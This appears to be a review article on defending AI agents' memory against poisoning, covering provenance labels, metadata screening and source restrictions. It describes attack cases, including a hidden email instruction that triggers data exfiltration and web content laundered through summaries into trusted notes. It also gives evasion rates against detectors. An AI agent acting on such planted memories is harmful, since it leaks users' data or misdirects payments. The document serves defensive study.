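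Separate memory stores limit how far an entry can spread. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes keeping each agent's memory private unless someone explicitly shares it. Lin and colleagues describe a system that checks an entry again when it moves from private to shared memory, because a second agent may use it for a different task.

Expiry shortens the time that poisoned entries survive. In the earlier example, cutting the expiry period from 90 days to 30 would reduce the number of poisoned entries in the store from 270 to 90. The shorter period would also delete legitimate entries from the same sources, so a developer might apply it only to untrusted entries that nobody has confirmed.

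Rolling memory back to a snapshot, which OWASP's tool allows, also deletes every legitimate entry written since. With provenance records, a developer can instead delete only one source's entries and everything the agent derived from them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends both expiry and rollback, but notes that removal becomes harder once an agent has passed its memories to others. Tamper-evident storage can reveal that someone has changed an entry, but it can't detect an entry that was false when it was written.

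### Metadata that exposes coordinated writes

Spam filters could catch bulk campaigns by their repetition, and MemShield, the retrieval screen by Deshmukh and Das, looks for something similar in memory. When the agent retrieves a batch of entries, MemShield first ignores what they say and calculates three numbers:

- the share of pairs written within a short time of each other
- 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries
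- the largest share of entries that come from the same session or other context.

In one example, an attacker's account writes three entries within four seconds in one session, and the agent retrieves them along with a much older legitimate entry. Three of the six pairs of entries are close in time (0.50), two writers produced the four entries (0.50), and three of the four entries share a session (0.75). A formula combines these numbers into a score of 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags the batch. It passes less clear batches to a language model.

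The language model alone detected 38% of poisoned batches on average, and the metadata alone detected 99%. Combining the two kept detection at 99% with 68% fewer calls to the model. This is strong evidence that records of who wrote an entry, and when, can reveal attacks that a model misses in the text.

MemShield flagged 9.6% of clean batches, according to the slides, although according to the abstract it stayed within a theoretical limit of about 8.2%. If 1 in 1,000 retrievals contained a coordinated attack, only about 1% of flagged batches would be poisoned. An agent that writes several notes after a long meeting might produce the same pattern as an attacker. Detection fell to 73% when attackers changed writers, 87% when they spread out their writes, and 47% when they avoided all three signals. MemShield doesn't try to catch a single poisoned entry, which has no pattern to compare.

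### What restricting sources costs

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested controls that don't depend on coordination. In the attack, someone who uses an AI assistant receives an email containing a hidden instruction, which the assistant reads and saves. When the user later mentions a topic such as tax or health, the assistant emails the user's details to the attacker. An automated search refined the attack against each control, which few tests of screening models have done.

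The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions. The two memories are a searchable archive of conversations and a store of facts that a model extracts from them. "Tasks" is the average success rate on seven kinds of ordinary work.

| Control | Archive: attacks | Archive: tasks | Facts: attacks | Facts: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | 80% | 94% |
| Store only what the user writes | 5% | 89% | 10% | 76% |
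| Store nothing once the assistant has read the inbox | 5% | 71% | 5% | 66% |
| Cut entries to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | 20% | 79% |
| Label untrusted entries and block sending | 0% | 71% | 0% | 65% |

Storing only the user's own messages gave the best balance between security and usefulness on the archive. Some of the attacks that still succeeded may not have depended on memory, because the attack also worked 5% of the time on an assistant without memory. The restriction mainly hurt recall of the assistant's own earlier suggestions, where success fell from 95% to 25%. That would barely affect someone who uses memory for personal preferences, but it would make an assistant unusable for managing a plan over several weeks.

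The last control in the table labels everything the assistant saves after reading the inbox as untrusted. Any session that retrieves such an entry or reads the inbox can no longer send mail. No attack succeeded on either tested model, and Das and colleagues prove that none can succeed as long as the labels are complete. But two of the seven kinds of task failed every time, including replying to an email with text the user had dictated.

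Labelling individual entries should disrupt the agent's work less than restricting whole sessions, as *AgentKernel* argues. Louck narrows the check further, to the detail that decides a consequential action, such as the payee of a payment. Software labels each entry with its origin, based on the channel it arrived through, and the label stays the same however often the agent rewrites the text. If the payee came from an untrusted entry, the payment goes ahead only when two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user authorises that exact payment. The authorisation works once, for one payee and one amount, so an attacker can't reuse it.

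Every attack against this system failed on all eight models, including 1,152 attempts based on four attacks published by other researchers. The system allowed every legitimate action that had two confirmations. When Louck removed the route for confirming outside information, usefulness fell from 96% to 77%, which means that much of the system's value comes from having other records to consult. The check took about a microsecond, compared with about two seconds for a model that judged content.

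Louck designed both the defence and most of the tests, and the results depend on the labels being correct. The system also does nothing about poisoned entries that only bias the agent's advice.

### How an agent becomes the author of a stranger's claim

Provenance is most easily lost when an agent summarises. If an agent reads a web page and writes a note about it, a simple record of who wrote the note identifies the agent rather than the page. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that recommends resuming a certain workflow, and an agent's summary that describes the workflow as the user's own. In one test with a small model, 99% of summaries gave outside content this kind of false authority, but only 8% of the attacks led to an unauthorised action. The low figure is only slightly reassuring, because another agent might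 act on the same summary.

Screening the summary afterwards can't restore the missing source, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also argues. Louck tested such screening by asking a language model to score entries for malice and trying different thresholds. To stop every attack that had passed through a summary or another disguise, the model had to block every legitimate action too. At the strictest threshold that blocked no legitimate actions, 26% of attacks still worked.

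Nor is it enough to write the source into the text. When Xu and colleagues had the summariser mention where claims came from but didn't enforce any restrictions, attacks still succeeded at least 97% of the time in two tests. They therefore keep the labels in separate fields that the model can't edit, and apply a simple rule:

authority of a claim = lowest authority among the sources that support it

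Suppose a note combines an account number from a web page with a user's remark that a supplier is reliable. The account number keeps the web page's low authority, whatever else the note contains. The agent can still read the note, but it can't use the number for a payment without a recorded confirmation from the user.

With intact labels, no unauthorised high-risk action got through. When 20% of the provenance records were missing, still none got through, but success on legitimate tasks fell to 81%. When attackers could forge 10% of confirmations, about 9% of attacks worked. The legitimate high-risk tasks all came with a confirmation already on record, so the tests didn't measure how often people would have to give one or whether they would start approving requests without reading them.

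Summaries of long sessions are harder to label. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that a memory manager chooses what to store, so a developer can check each choice, whereas an agent running out of room has to condense everything at once. Giving the whole summary the label of its least trusted sentence would be safe, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* warns that this could prevent much of the agent's useful work. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) suggests a partial solution, which is to keep the user's messages complete and in order, and to use them rather than the summary to decide what the user has authorised.

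Windows adds a hidden tag to files downloaded from the internet, and in 2022 Microsoft made Office block macros, small programs inside documents, in tagged files. The security company Proofpoint reported that attackers' use of macros fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, as Microsoft announced and introduced the restrictions. Many attackers switched to disk images and other container files. Windows tagged the container but not always the files inside, so malware could arrive with no record of its origin. Microsoft could fix this by copying the tag to the extracted files, because it is clear which files came out of a container. Copying tags is harder in an agent's memory, because it is much less clear which sentences in a summary came from a particular web page.

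### Trusted sources that are wrong

A memory entry can be false even when its label correctly identifies a trusted source. A manager may misremember the refund limit, or a criminal may take over a supplier's real mailbox and announce a new bank account. SolarWinds' signature likewise correctly identified SolarWinds as the source of updates that contained malware.

Louck's requirement for two independent confirmations limits the damage from one compromised source. For example, a false account number sent from the supplier's mailbox would also have to match the company's own register. But if an assistant had earlier copied the number from the email into the register, the register would not be an independent confirmation. Criminals already fake this kind of agreement. Kaspersky reports that some now add invented forwarded messages to their emails to make a payment request more convincing.

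Confirmation also requires trusted sources to check. A company usually has records of its suppliers and staff, but an agent helping someone plan a holiday may have only untrusted web pages. If that agent had to find two trusted sources for each entry, it would ask the user about everything, but without the requirement it would let a false entry through.

### Replacing the screen or adding to it

Louck argues that content is the wrong thing for defences to judge, because an attacker can always change it. The evidence mostly supports this for consequential actions. Controls based on origin stopped attacks that content judges missed, and they stayed effective against an automated attacker that kept adapting. They also reduce the base-rate problem, because a person has to confirm only the few actions that depend on untrusted information. If a company paid 300 new or changed accounts in three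 months, spending two minutes to confirm each one would take ten hours. In the earlier example, reviewing everything that PromptArmor flagged took 336 hours.

Das and colleagues instead treat controls on memory as one defence to combine with others, as the email industry did. Google was already authenticating senders when it trained a new language model on phishing, malware and spam, according to its *Email scams surge over the holiday*. Users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier, but Google had introduced several changes and doesn't separate their effects.

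Memory screening is still useful where a developer can learn little from an entry's origin. It can catch commands in documents that the agent has to read, and some poisoned advice that never leads to a payment or an email. It can also look for suspicious entries from trusted sources, which a control based only on origin would let through. A cautious policy on what the agent saves would leave fewer entries to screen.

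The combination becomes dangerous if a screen's approval can make an untrusted entry trusted. Xu and colleagues asked a model whether a memory's apparent source justified an action. A strict version of this check blocked every legitimate task, and a permissive version let 98% of attacks through. A developer can avoid the danger by letting the screen block or hold entries but never raise their authority. A mistaken approval would then leave the entry's label unchanged, and a payment that relied on the entry would still need independent confirmation.
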